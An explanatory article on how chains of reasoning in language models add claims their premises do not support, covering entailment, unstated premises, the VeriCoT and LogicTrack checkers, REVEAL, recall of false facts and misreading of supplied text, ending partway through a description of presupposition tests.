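# How chains of reasoning add claims unsupported by their premises

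## What does it mean for a reasoning step to go beyond its premises?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, having learned from an enormous body of writing which piece tends to come next. Many of these models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer a question. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish the query (the question plus any accompanying documents), the reasoning trace (their name for the chain of thought), and the answer. Often a step in the trace contains a claim that neither the query nor the earlier steps support, and later steps rely on it as if it were established.

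Writing down the steps can help a model reason. A model runs a computation of fixed depth for each piece of text it produces, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some problems need more sequential steps than that depth allows. Once the model has written a partial result, it can take that result as input and continue from there, so a longer chain allows a longer computation. The written steps also give an outsider something to inspect, which the numbers inside the network mostly don't.

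A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such models, still new in 2024, as "specially trained cousins" of ordinary language models. The training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model until it produces text similar to worked examples (questions with written-out solutions). In the second, reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass tests, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of text that led to successful attempts more likely.

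Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, credit DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with establishing the pairing of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages, and that fine-tuning the model first fixed the problem. In its basic form, the reinforcement learning stage rewards only the final answer, so a chain that reaches the right number using an invented fact earns the same reward as one that reaches it without inventing anything.

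### Premises, entailment and added claims

The terms for describing an invented fact like this come mostly from logic. In an argument, some parts (the premises) support another part (the conclusion), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021). Each step in a chain of thought is a small conclusion, and its premises are the statements it relies on, from the query or from earlier in the chain. For mathematics, *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) also requires the set of premises to be minimal, meaning that the earlier steps in it are together enough to verify the step, but would not be if any one were removed.

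Premises entail a conclusion when their truth guarantees its truth. Inferences in everyday language rarely meet that standard, so some researchers treat entailment as a matter of probability. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses an entailment model that takes a set of premises and a hypothesis and returns a probability from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the premises are that Sarah puts on her running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk as the sun sets. The hypothesis that she is going for an evening run might score 0.85.

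You et al. also divide a chain into base claims (here called given claims), which the question or its documents supply, and derived claims, which the model writes. A derived claim is an added claim if the given claims and the steps already established do not together entail it. Its entry point is the step where it first appears.

Whether a step adds anything depends on the kind of inference behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sorts inferences into three kinds:

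- **Deduction.** All As are Bs, and this is an A, so this is a B. The premises already contain the conclusion, and if they are true it has to be true.
- **Induction.** Of Flemish college students, 96 per cent speak both Dutch and French. Louise is a Flemish college student, so Louise speaks both. The conclusion rests on frequencies, and Louise may belong to the other 4 per cent.
- **Abduction, or inference to the best explanation.** Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship. Somebody has just seen them jogging together. They must have made up, because that would best explain the jogging.

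Philosophers call induction and abduction "ampliative", meaning that the conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain. New information can therefore undo the conclusion even when every premise still holds, which cannot happen with a valid deduction. For example, if Tim and Harry turn out to be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, the guess that they reconciled becomes much weaker. Bas van Fraassen also objects that people using abduction compare only the explanations they have thought of, and the best of those may be "the best of a bad lot".

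### A worked example

Suppose a model receives these facts. An invoice for €5,000 bears the date 3 March and is payable within 30 days. The customer paid it on 10 April. Does the customer owe anything more? The model writes:

1. The invoice was due on 2 April.
2. The payment was eight days late.
3. Such contracts carry a 2% late fee.
4. The customer owes a fee.
5. The fee is €100.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct calendar arithmetic. Step 3 introduces the unsupported claim, since the supplied facts don't mention a fee. Steps 4 and 5 follow from it if "such contracts" means every contract of this sort and the 2% is a flat charge on the invoice amount. (If the phrase means only that most such contracts carry the fee, step 4 is itself an induction, and this customer may have signed one of the exceptions.) Any doubt about step 3 carries over to steps 4 and 5, even if the arithmetic is correct.

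Step 3 may still be true. You et al. make the same distinction in their example of a runner, where "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" does not follow from anything about shoes and stretching, yet nothing shows that it is untrue. In the invoice case, someone could read the contract to check. If it sets a flat fee of 2%, the model's answer was correct, though nothing the model received supported it. If it sets a fee of 1%, step 4 still holds and step 5 is wrong by €50. If it has no late-fee clause, the contract supports neither step.

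A step can also be false even though its premises support it. If the invoice has a misprint and its real date was 13 March, Step 1 is false but still follows from the given claims. Support depends only on the premises, so a checker that compares a chain only with its query can judge whether a step is supported, but not whether it is true.

### Premises that nobody states

The model might have left step 3 out and written: "The customer paid eight days late and therefore owes €100." Arguments like this one, with a premise or a conclusion unstated, are enthymemes. They are the normal form of argument outside textbooks, as Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, observe. In their example the weather report predicts rain (r), so you should take an umbrella (u). On its own r does not entail u. Add the premise "if the report predicts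 rain, take an umbrella" and entailment returns:

{r} ⊬ u, but {r, r → u} ⊢ u

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) summarises an old objection to this repair, which is that any argument becomes valid if you add the conditional "if these premises, then this conclusion". For the invoice, that conditional is "if a customer pays this invoice eight days late, the customer owes €100". Adding it makes the argument valid but gives no reason to believe in the fee. So a valid reconstruction shows what an argument needs, but someone still has to find out whether the needed premise is true.

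There is also usually more than one candidate for the missing premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a common policy of choosing the weakest premise that still connects the stated ones to the conclusion, since that makes the argument as credible as possible. By that standard, step 3 is stronger than the argument needs. A claim about this one contract would be enough, and easier to check than a claim about a whole class of contracts.

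People leave premises out because spelling out what everyone already accepts wastes time. Pastor and Oostdijk argue that this habit also lets doubtful claims go unchallenged. They cite a study of Italian campaign slogans by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues, in which voters mostly didn't challenge contestable claims that the slogans only implied. Pilot versions that stated the same claims outright met immediate resistance. The study concerns voters and slogans, so it is only suggestive about people reading a model's reasoning. Still, it is a reason to prefer the five-step chain to the one-line version. Neither supports the 2% fee, but the five-step chain states it, so a reader can ask where it came from.

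### Three faults, and two meanings of "sound"

A bad step can be bad in different ways, and You and colleagues fit three of them into one algebra problem. The problem states that x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. A step in the model's solution copies the fraction as 3/5, which misstates what was given. The next step turns the miscopied equation into 5x = 9x − 20, where correct multiplication gives 9x − 21: an invalid inference. The step after that solves 5x = 9x − 20 and gets x = 5. Its algebra is faultless and its result is wrong, because the equation it started from was wrong. That is a propagated error. (The correct answer to the original problem is 14.)

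These distinctions also apply to the invoice chain. A step that gave the invoice date as 13 March, when the document has 3 March, would misstate the given claims, and step 3 goes beyond them. In both cases, the content of the step does not match what the model received. Counting thirty days from 3 March and arriving at 5 April would be an invalid inference. Steps 4 and 5 correspond to the propagated error, although "error" is not quite the right word, since the contract may turn out to contain the fee.

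The same sentence can be a different kind of error depending on its context. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a reasoning step that falsely states that Einstein died in 1965. If the query gives the year as 1955, the step misstates its source. If earlier steps establish that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is a bad inference from them.

Propagated errors deserve their own category because they are repaired differently. Mukherjee and colleagues, who call them accumulation errors, object that earlier work discarded every step after the first mistake. Doing so can throw away sound steps. If the invoice chain had a sixth step noting that the customer paid more than a week after the due date, that step would rest on steps 1 and 2 alone and would stand whatever the contract contained. Steps 4 and 5 need no separate correction, because they can be worked out again once step 3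 is settled. Automated checkers use these dependencies by testing each step against its own premises.

The word "sound" can confuse readers who come to this literature from philosophy. In logic, an argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* notes that a sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, though an unsound one may have a true conclusion by luck. You et al. use "sound" more narrowly. Their strict version requires that the preceding claims entail every derived claim, but it assumes that the base claims are accurate and leaves an outside process to establish that. A correct calculation of a due date from a misprinted invoice date would pass this test despite its false result, while a logician would call the argument valid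 but unsound.

### Why a ban on additions would not work

A rule that a model may write only steps its premises entail would exclude almost all useful reasoning. Applied strictly, it would exclude even step 1 of the invoice chain, because the query does not include the number of days in March or the convention that day one of the thirty is the day after the invoice date. *VeriCoT* (2025), which presents a system for translating reasoning steps into formal logic, allows for unstated premises like these. When the statements so far neither entail nor contradict a step, the system looks for supporting premises in the supplied documents or in common sense (one of the paper's examples is "a father is a parent").

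Experts disagree about which background knowledge a reasoning step can use without stating it, which is a matter of judgement. Logicians dispute whether "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has a hidden premise. Lee and Hockenmaier found that one research team had marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as a necessary step in a set of science explanations, while another had marked it as unnecessary.

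Sometimes the purpose of reasoning is to add a claim that the premises don't entail. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus departed from its predicted orbit. Their observations didn't entail an eighth planet, but John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately proposed one as the best explanation, and astronomers soon discovered Neptune. Medical diagnosis works in much the same way. Philosophers use the term "the scandal of deduction" for the worry that a valid deduction cannot tell anyone anything new, because its conclusion never goes beyond its premises.

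A model can state the claim it adds as a condition. In the invoice case, it could write, "If this contract carries a flat 2% late fee, the customer owes €100." That sentence follows from the given claims and ordinary arithmetic, and someone can check the 2% fee against the contract.

### Support and faithfulness

Whether the premises support a step is a separate question from whether the step played any part in producing the answer. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "faithfulness" is used for both. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the word most often means consistency with the query and the earlier steps, but that other authors use it to mean an accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. It is clearer to call the first property "support" and keep "faithfulness" for the second. "Hallucination" is also defined inconsistently. Some authors count any nonsensical or unsupported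 content, while others count only content that the source material does not support, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from validity. A trace is faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another. Either can occur without the other. If the model really did get to €100 by assuming a 2% fee, the chain faithfully records unsupported reasoning. Suppose instead that the query had included the contract, with its 2% clause, but the model got €100 by matching the question to a similar exercise from its training and wrote the steps as a justification. Every step would then be supported, but the chain would be unfaithful.

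Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, we could change step 3 to read 3% and let the model continue. An answer of €150 would suggest that the step affected the answer. If the model still answers €100, the written chain is weak evidence of how it reached that answer. Neither result would show whether the contract contains a late fee.

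## How much has to be added before a chain of thought follows from its premises?

Hardly any chain of thought follows strictly from what it states. *VeriCoT*, by a team at the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon Web Services, measures this on three sets of questions. Between 0.6% and 3.3% of chains passed the team's checker when it supplied no premises, and between 15.2% and 45.2% passed when it could fill in missing ones. A chain can fail the check for reasons unrelated to invented facts, so these figures are easy to misread.

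### How the checker works

The system goes through a chain one step at a time and keeps a list of established statements, which is empty at the start. Each step goes through up to four stages:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for objects, their properties and words such as "all" and "some". If the translation keeps failing, the system marks the step *untranslatable*.
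2. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, compares the step with the list. If the two cannot both be true, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. The solver then supposes that the list is true and the step false. If that is impossible, the list entails the step, which passes and joins the list.
4. If the list neither entails nor rules out the step, a language model proposes missing premises from the question, the documents or common sense. The system drops any that conflict with the list. If the rest close the gap, the step passes. Otherwise it is *ungrounded*.

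A chain passes only if every step does. The solver doesn't check whether premises are believable, and the developers admit that it would accept "the sky is purple". They therefore add an optional stage in which another language model checks whether a premise from a document is supported by that document, and whether a premise from common sense is acceptable in context.

In the paper's main example, a document grants benefits to any child who is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie, a boy born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob. The question is whether he qualifies in 2023, and the chain of thought that answers it has four steps.

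Because the list is empty, even the step "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob" needs a premise. The system finds a premise in the question that is identical to the step.

**"Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023."** Nothing on the list connects birth years with ages, so the language model supplies a common-sense rule for any person x and year y:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

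With 2023 and 2005 filled in, the limit is 18.

The document doesn't state that "a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies," but its rule covers everyone under 21, which includes everyone 18 or younger. Once the system adds that rule to the premises, the step follows.

**"Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023."** This follows from what is already on the list.

So the chain needed three premises, and only the rule about ages goes beyond the given claims.

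The developers also discuss a faulty version of the second step, "Charlie is at most 15", and state that the system would report a contradiction. With the premise as printed, it would instead label the step ungrounded, because anyone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so both statements can be true. A contradiction requires a lower limit as well, for example that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. The mistake does not undermine the method, but it shows that the label on a bad step depends on which premises the language model supplies.

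### What the pass rates measure

The team tested the system on 400 questions from ProofWriter (artificial puzzles made of facts and rules), 340 from BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and 367 from SARA (problems in US tax law). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024, generated the chains. The last row of the table is calculated from the other published figures.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
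|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that pass, no premises generated | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Chains that pass, premises generated | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Correct answers among passing chains | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Correct answers among failing chains | 61% | 80% | 79% |

The developers call passing the check a strong predictor of a correct answer. This is true on ProofWriter. On BioASQ, passing chains were right 84% of the time and failing chains 80%, but only about 86 chains passed, so chance could easily produce a gap that small. On tax law, a pass predicts correctness better than on BioASQ but less well than on ProofWriter, and two thirds of all chains reached the correct answer but failed the check.

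A ProofWriter puzzle contains the facts and rules that its solution needs, so the jump from 3.3% to 45.2% doesn't measure how much outside content the chains used. Most of the premises that the system supplied were presumably claims given in the puzzle that the chain had used without first stating them as a separate step. Others were trivial, such as the premise in one puzzle that a mouse and a tiger are different animals. The published results don't show how many premises came from the question or documents and how many from common sense, so we can't tell from them how many claims the chains added.

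The two versions of the checker also follow different rules. In the version without premise generation, a step that draws on a document, background knowledge or common sense only has to be consistent with the list, while an inference has to be entailed by it. The first rule is lenient, so it probably doesn't explain the low scores. But it does mean that the two rows of the table differ in more than one respect. (The 0.6% for tax law is also just two chains.)

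### Three chains that failed

Ungrounded steps were the most common failure, and the developers conclude that models make too many assumptions. They give one example of each of the three kinds of failure, and the final answer was correct in every example.

The ungrounded step comes from the puzzle with the mouse and the tiger. The question is whether the mouse visits the rabbit, and three of the supplied rules lead to the answer. The model also wrote that "no other eating relationships exist" besides the one it had just used. The argument doesn't need this claim, and the system's formula for it is false because the puzzle also states that the rabbit eats the dog. But the system had not put that fact on its list, so the solver found no contradiction. As written, the algorithm adds an ungrounded step to the list anyway, and later steps that build on it can still pass, so the error label stays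 on the step that introduced the claim. When the system prompted the model for a rewrite, the model dropped the claim and the chain passed.

The contradiction is more serious. One BioASQ question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The chain states that these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) but later concludes that they admit large therapeutic molecules. The system added the premise that such molecules exceed 1,000 daltons, and the solver detected the conflict, which a reader could easily miss.

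The rewritten chain starts from a particular connexin channel, Cx43, and passes, but the printed formulas still contain the conflict. In them, Cx43 is a hemichannel, hemichannels admit nothing over 1,000 daltons, Cx43 admits macromolecules, and macromolecules exceed 1,000 daltons. If any Cx43 channels exist, these claims can all be true only if no macromolecules exist. The solver reports no contradiction because the formulas don't include the claim that macromolecules exist.

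The tax-law chain included a step stating that "there might be jurisdictional implications" because the employer was American. The system could not translate "might", so it marked the step untranslatable. The model then deleted the step, and the shorter chain passed. The check therefore removed a caveat that may or may not have mattered, without correcting any error.

### Rewriting and training

Rewriting the chains after feedback from the checker raised pass rates from 45.2% to 60.1% on ProofWriter, from 25.3% to 33.4% on BioASQ and from 15.2% to 25.2% on tax law. Accuracy changed little, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by about one point on the other two.

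The version without premise generation gained far more, going from 3.3% to 30.7% on ProofWriter, from 2.9% to 29.7% on BioASQ and from 0.6% to 16.1% on tax law. When a model is shown which steps lack support, it can apparently write down much of the missing material itself. Some of that gain may be cosmetic, though, because an assumption the model presents as background knowledge has to meet only the lenient rule.

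The team also used the checker to select training data for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning on about 1,200 chains that had passed gave 51.1% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% for chains picked at random. It did not make the model's own chains more likely to pass (23.2% against 24.6%). The pass rate rose only after a further round of training on about 900 pairs, each with one passing and one failing chain for the same question. It reached 27.8% on ProofWriter and 26.8% on BioASQ.

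The 2026 conference version of *VeriCoT* adds a brief reinforcement learning run. Adding a reward for passing the check to the reward for correct answers raised accuracy by about one point on each dataset. The run lasted only four training steps, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Newer models

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, the newest from 2025, on eight datasets, including ProofWriter and SARA. They counted failing steps, whereas *VeriCoT* counts failing chains. They also required the model to divide each step into its context, an explanation with any background assumptions, and a conclusion, so the model had to state its own missing premises.

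GPT-5-nano, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered every ProofWriter question correctly, but about 25% of its steps still failed. On tax law, 38% failed. If failures were independent, a five-step chain with a 25% failure rate per step would pass in full only about 24% of the time.

A larger share of steps failed for Google's Gemini 2.5 than for much weaker models. On ProofWriter, it was right 88% of the time, and 65% of its steps failed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, was right 60% of the time, and 41% of its steps failed. The share of failed steps is therefore a poor measure of bad reasoning. It probably reflects how each model words its steps and how well the translation handles that wording. A Qwen model's 100% failure rate on a science dataset doesn't reflect the quality of its reasoning, because the model gave its answers without any steps.

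No comparable figures seem to exist for models released in 2026. These models are much stronger at long tasks and mathematics, but the Gemini result is a reason not to assume that they leave less unstated.

### The premise that always works

According to one step that passed in the tax-law chain, Section 3306(c)(1) of the statute covers all agricultural labour. To support this step, the system added the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, and labelled it "commonsense". In the printed code, the premise and the core of the step are the same formula. The text supplied with the question included the similar statement that the section "applies to agricultural labor", but this leaves open whether there are exceptions.

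Charlie's first step also had a premise identical to itself, but this was harmless because the question contained that statement. A solver cannot distinguish the two cases, since any statement entails itself.

The difficulty is general, since the conditional "if these premises, then this conclusion" can rescue any argument, as it did for the invoice. A cleverer choice of premise cannot avoid that conditional. Write P for the original premises taken together and c for the conclusion. An extra premise q closes the gap exactly when q entails the conditional:

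P, q ⊨ c if and only if q ⊨ (P → c)

The conditional is therefore the weakest adequate premise, since every other adequate premise implies it. Without a further restriction, the policy of supplying the weakest premise that connects an argument to its conclusion fails, because it always selects this trivial conditional.

Pastor and Oostdijk, who study unstated premises in political tweets, accept that requiring entailment is "nearly vacuous" by itself. They still use it to test completeness, because a valid reconstructed argument has no hidden steps left. They judge the quality of the reconstruction separately, using argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of everyday argument.

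One of their tweets argues that a vaccine's ability to prevent infection was never proven, because Birx (Deborah Birx, a US health official during the covid pandemic) says so. The trivial repair is "if Birx says it wasn't proven, it wasn't". Their annotators instead have to identify a pattern, in this case the argument from position to know:

- S is in a position to know about subject D.
- S asserts p about D.
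- Therefore p.

The missing premise is now "Birx is in a position to know about vaccines". This changes little logically, because the reconstruction still needs a conditional leading from the premises to the conclusion. But in practice, readers now have a claim about Birx that they can look into and a pattern of argument that they know can fail.

Hu and colleagues place a different restriction on premises. Their system rejects a step's premises if they conflict with one another, borrow from the statement the chain is meant to prove, or rest on unacceptable common sense. It scores this separately from the solver's verdict and makes the model redo steps with low scores. Better premises alone did not produce steps that followed from them when GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, worked on tax law. With no intervention, 33% of its steps failed. Redoing steps only for bad premises left 37% failing,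 redoing them only on the solver's verdict left 16%, and doing both left 11%.

Something still has to decide which premises are acceptable, and *VeriCoT* uses a language model as the judge. The judge found that the source text supported 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to it, depending on the dataset. It accepted 93.0% of the common-sense premises on BioASQ, 90.5% on ProofWriter and 83.9% on tax law, where a wrong rule can change what somebody owes. It considered roughly a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary. These figures are one language model's ratings of another's work, with no human ratings to compare them against.

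### Whose premise is it?

A language model can usually find a route from a premise to whatever conclusion someone asks for. Feng and Hunter use this ability deliberately, with a prompt that gives the model a premise and a claim and requests one line of reasoning that reaches the claim and another that reaches a different conclusion. In an example from one of their datasets, the premise is that Jane teaches piano, and the claim is that she spent the morning with coffee and a book. Adding "None of Jane's students had a lesson that day" makes the claim plausible, while adding "Two of Jane's students were early for their lessons" makes it implausible. Both additions fit the premise equally well, and only facts about Jane's day could decide between them.

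Feng and Hunter then tested how often their solver could derive a claim from its premise when the claim was supposed to follow. On short everyday stories, the rate was 50% with no added premise, 52% with the dataset's own premise added, 62% with one generated step and 72% with three. On arguments from debates, the rate rose from 28% with nothing added to 56% with three generated steps.

These gains should be discounted somewhat. The solver treats phrases with similar meanings, such as "tiger walks" and "tiger moves", as identical, which is presumably why half the stories passed with nothing added. The model could also see the claim when it wrote its premises. The claim followed more often when the model added more premises, but the experiment did not test whether those premises were true.

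In a follow-up, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) tell the model in advance whether the claim follows from the premise or contradicts it. The model then writes either one or six intermediate steps to make the connection explicit. This is a sensible way to work out what a human author may have had in mind, if we already know that the author meant one statement to support the other. But it would be circular as a check on a model's reasoning, because the model would be told that the claim follows and then asked to write steps that support it.

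Reconstructing unstated assumptions is risky even when the author is human. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a warning from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his colleagues that attributing an unstated assumption to a speaker may create a straw man, a distorted version of the argument that is easier to attack. A checker that searches for support can make the opposite mistake and credit a chain with a better reason than the model used. This may have happened with the tax-law chain. The model may have assumed that the section has no exceptions, or it may never have produced anything corresponding to that assumption. The system would list the same premise in either case.

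People don't agree on what is missing either. Pastor and Oostdijk had at least three annotators read each of 1,482 tweets and decide whether it contained an argument with an unstated part. Agreement was 0.516, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. In an earlier trial, it rose from 0.018 in the first round to 0.454 in the third, after the researchers had made annotators spell out each argument and had narrowed the topics. Angry tweets are harder to interpret than a calculation of somebody's age, so agreement about chains of thought may well be higher. Still, there is probably no single correct number of missing premises, since most people would accept Charlie's age without a stated rule but the solver can't derive it without one.

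This kind of check does give the reader a list of premises with a source beside each. The list for Charlie has three, and the reader can confirm the one marked as common sense in a few seconds. In the tax case, a rule about the scope of a statute is also marked as common sense, and that is the premise to look up.

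## Where do the unsupported claims come from?

In the invoice example, the 2% late fee could have entered the chain in several ways. The model may have added it because similar contracts in its training data often carry such a fee. If the query had included the contract, the model could have misread another clause, such as a 2% discount for early payment. The user may have asked how much the late fee was, which implies that there is one. Or the model may have begun an argument that the customer owed money and generated a fee to complete it. Step 3 could look the same in every case, but a reader who knew where the fee came from would know whether to check the contract, the user's question or an outside source.

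### Facts and inferences need different checks

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a set of reasoning chains in which people labelled each step by what would justify it. Attribution steps state a fact to check against an outside source, logic steps draw a conclusion from earlier steps, and a few steps do both.

In one of the team's examples, the chain lists populations of 39.53 million for Texas and 39.24 million for California, and ends with the conclusion that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows from those figures, so the chain passes the logic check, which takes all stated facts as true. But the Texas figure is wrong, and finding that error requires a source. A source check could confirm both population figures in a chain and still miss a wrong conclusion drawn from them. The team found that the two checks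 interfere with each other when one person does both at once, so it made them separate tasks.

In the REVEAL dataset, stated facts lacked full support much more often than inferences were wrong. The main part of the dataset has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, written by the now very old models GPT-3, Flan-PaLM and Flan-UL2. Annotators checked each step that stated a fact against up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The paragraphs fully supported 43.8% of these steps, while 87.5% of the steps that drew an inference were correct. About 77% of chains had at least one step without full support, and 18.5% had a logical error.

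Many of the unsupported steps were true, though. For 38.6% of attribution steps, the paragraphs neither supported nor contradicted the claim. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these by hand and found that 19 were false. In 13 of the others, the paragraph was relevant but the reader also needed to know, for example, that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery. One of the four question sets also requires estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week, which readers can rarely check against Wikipedia.

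If the rate of 19 in 40 holds generally, about 18% of attribution steps were both unsupported and false, not counting any that the paragraphs contradicted. That is still higher than the 12.5% of logic steps that were wrong, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

### Recall from memory

The models in REVEAL answered without documents, so their facts had to come from memory. A language model's memory is what training has left in its parameters (the numbers inside the network), usually with no record of the source.

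Recalling extra facts can help even when a question needs no derivation at all. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models from 2025 that can run with reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. One question asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini 2.5 Flash got it wrong with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and got it right. It also got it right with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the other kings from its own list, so the list itself seems to have helped. (Some of the benefit has nothing to do with content. Replacing the reasoning with "Let me think." over and over raised accuracy on one dataset from 20.6% to 26.2%.)

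Some of the recalled facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 chains per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a model with web search to check the facts in them. On one dataset, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one false fact. On the other dataset, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so chains with false facts would end in wrong answers more often even if the false facts did no harm. When the team compared chains for the same question, this gap shrank but did not vanish. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 sources, that the team observed the false facts and did not insert them, so something else about those chains, such as low confidence, could explain the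 remaining gap.

A guess can also look like recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) presents evidence that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it also describes how a model might answer a question about the band Oasis without having stored the answer. The model recalls that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester club in the 1990s and that the club hosted early gigs by emerging bands. From these facts it infers the correct answer, the Boardwalk, but the same inference could be wrong for another Manchester band.

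*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) provides the newest evidence on how false facts get into a model's memory. Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on factual questions, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and dataset. They turned a sample of these false facts into multiple-choice questions, each with the false fact among four options. On average, the models picked a false fact 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded a chain of reasoning that contained it. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the rise was 0.17 points.

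The models memorised claims they had retracted about as strongly as claims they had let stand. In the paper's example of a retraction, a chain places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself and then answers the question correctly. Beyond picking options on a test, the models also became more likely to generate the false claims themselves. So a model can invent a claim in one chain and recall it in a later one.

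### Misreading the supplied text

Recall should matter less when the query contains everything the model needs. Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, used 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, each with the relevant rules and exceptions attached. Human annotators went through the answers that four models gave to 30 of the questions. The models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo) all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. Of 537 steps, 405 had no error. The annotators sorted the errors in the rest into three categories:

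| Premise error | What it covers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Misunderstanding, leaving out or misapplying part of the supplied text | 115 |
| Factual hallucination | Contradicting the facts of the case, or inventing some | 8 |
| Irrelevant premise | A statement that the answer doesn't need, or that leads away from it | 8 |

Outright invention was rare here, presumably because the models were given the rules. But the first category is broad enough to include applying a correctly understood rule in the wrong way. That is an invalid inference, not an added claim, so the 115 can't all count as misreadings.

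It can be hard to tell whether a model has misread a premise or added one. One question says that Marla has left Montana for a two-year course in Denver and has no firm plans for afterwards, and that her legal home is the place where she lives and intends to remain indefinitely. Many models conclude that her legal home is still Montana because the course lasts only two years. But under the supplied rule, someone with no definite plan to leave intends to remain "indefinitely", so the answer is Denver. The models have either read the word in its everyday sense or added the premise that a person on a fixed-length course plans to leave.

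Mishra and colleagues also observed that much of a typical chain repeats the supplied text, and that most errors fall in the smaller part where the model infers something new. A high share of error-free steps can therefore be misleading. In a larger automatic evaluation, 78.4% of GPT-4o's premises had no error and 73.7% of its answers were right, but only 44.5% of its chains combined a right answer with error-free premises. (GPT-4o was also the grader, so these figures are approximate.)

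Reasoning models misread much simpler material too. In a graph-colouring puzzle, the prompt lists which points are connected, and the model has to colour them so that no two connected points share a colour. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) covers o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several newer models, all of which sometimes invented connections. An extra connection can make a solvable puzzle look impossible. These inventions accounted for a significant fraction of each model's wrong answers, and for some models the vast majority. Because the reasoning that follows an invented connection may be faultless, Yu and colleagues recommend correcting the input in such cases instead of the logic.

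### Accepting the user's assumption

Sometimes the false claim is in the question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and put each one to the models in five ways. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx stands east of the Nile, the versions run roughly as follows:

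- **Level 0, neutral:** asks the model to verify whether it does.
- **Level 1, mild:** mentions having heard that it does, and asks for more.
- **Level 2, unequivocal:** calls the claim widely accepted and asks for further evidence.
- **Level 3, writing request:** cites "credible sources" and asks for help with an article confirming the claim.
- **Level 4, writing demand:** orders a comprehensive report confirming it.

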